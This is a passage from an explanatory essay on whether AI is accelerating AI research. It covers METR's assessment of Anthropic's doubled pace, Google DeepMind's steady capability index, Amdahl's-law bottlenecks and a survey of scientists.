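Suppose each doubling in the accelerating loop is one generation, and no generation can take less than a month. The first three doublings take 4.6 months as before, and every later one takes a month. After eight months, efficiency has grown 64-fold instead of infinitely, and it keeps doubling every month. This very fast exponential growth would slow if software approached some limit.

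The essay also warns that measurements over a short period can't show whether a loop will explode. Estimates of r may fall as easy ideas run out, and near the threshold a small error could change the conclusion. For example, either loop in the table could double the pace at one company.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence from inside an AI laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

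The main public measurement is a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

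When unreleased models are included, progress no longer fits the pattern of a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest that pattern.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how much faster AI must have made Anthropic's researchers for this to be true. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

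Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Ideas have also become harder to find after months of faster progress, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Anthropic also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

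Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share. More productive researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. One formula he uses makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

Tripling progress through labour alone would then take more than seven times as much labour. If compute for experiments also triples, three times as much labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments is a separate input, however. The distinction matters for forecasts because a loop that needs ever more computing power is limited by how fast companies can buy chips.

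Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's view was close to METR's but more cautious, and in August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report.

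METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weak evidence that the benefits reach work that is hard to check.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

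Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of internal code changes by September, but that only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected mistakes or rewrote important parts. That definition is strict, since three short instructions are enough to disqualify a request. Even so, the figures show that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research is going.

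In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI systems were helping to design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

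The two statements can both be true, even though this sounds like a reversal. In Forethought's model, research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same pace, because ideas get harder to find. AI could supply much of that extra effort while the index stays on its earlier trend. The four releases also differ mainly in their balance of speed and depth, so they don't represent four rounds of the loop. Alternatively, progress may have sped up after the October report. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would distinguish these explanations, and a company promoting new models has a reason to describe them favourably.

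The contrast with Anthropic may reflect a difference between the companies or between their indexes. Either way, widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily double the pace of research.

### Faster ideas and longer queues

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the remaining steps limit the gain. This is Amdahl's law, which Huxiu applies to AI research, where training runs, power supplies and new data centres take months or years. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes

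1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Speeding up 80% of a project tenfold makes the whole project about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast.

Scientists already seem to be running into such limits. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

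These are scientists' own estimates, and Google and Google DeepMind took part in the study. If scientists really do save seven hours of a 40-hour week, they could do about 21% more in the same time, far less than the speed-up Cotra infers for Anthropic's researchers. One possible reason is that a programmer can test code immediately, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to produce ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so its backlog grew by two a month. With AI, it produces fifteen and tests ten. The backlog now grows by five a month, but the laboratory tests 25% more hypotheses. If AI also helps it choose the most promising ones to test, discoveries could rise by more than 25%.

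People who expect general progress can reply that bottlenecks slow growth but don't limit how far it can go. A laboratory that tests ten hypotheses a month keeps learning however long its queue gets. It can also build more equipment, automate its experiments or find quicker tests, each of which moves the bottleneck elsewhere.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that progress will hit a ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth can stay exponential. If the laboratory can never test more than ten hypotheses a month, it will have tested at most 120 after one year and 240 after two, which is linear growth. Choosing better hypotheses would make each test more valuable, but only up to a point. For growth to stay exponential, the slowest necessary step has to keep speeding up too. In a field where results take years to arrive, AI's progress could therefore fall further and further behind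 its progress in mathematics without ever reaching a plateau.

### Would a better algorithm learn judgement?

Even a very successful loop might mainly make AI more efficient, able to do the same work with less computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that even with unlimited computing power, current systems would still be weak in fields where no program can rate the output.

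Gains in checkable fields would spread to the rest only if AI research found algorithms that let models learn well from few or poor judgements of their answers. Automated research should be able to reduce the number of judgements a model needs, since that number is easy to measure. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is also encouraging, because pretraining needs no judgements.

Poor judgements are harder to overcome. If an algorithm needed a hundredth as many graded memos, lawyers could spend days grading each one instead of an hour. That would help if their mistakes came from haste. But the algorithm would be just as likely to learn a bias that all the lawyers share, and only results from real cases could show whether its advice was any better.
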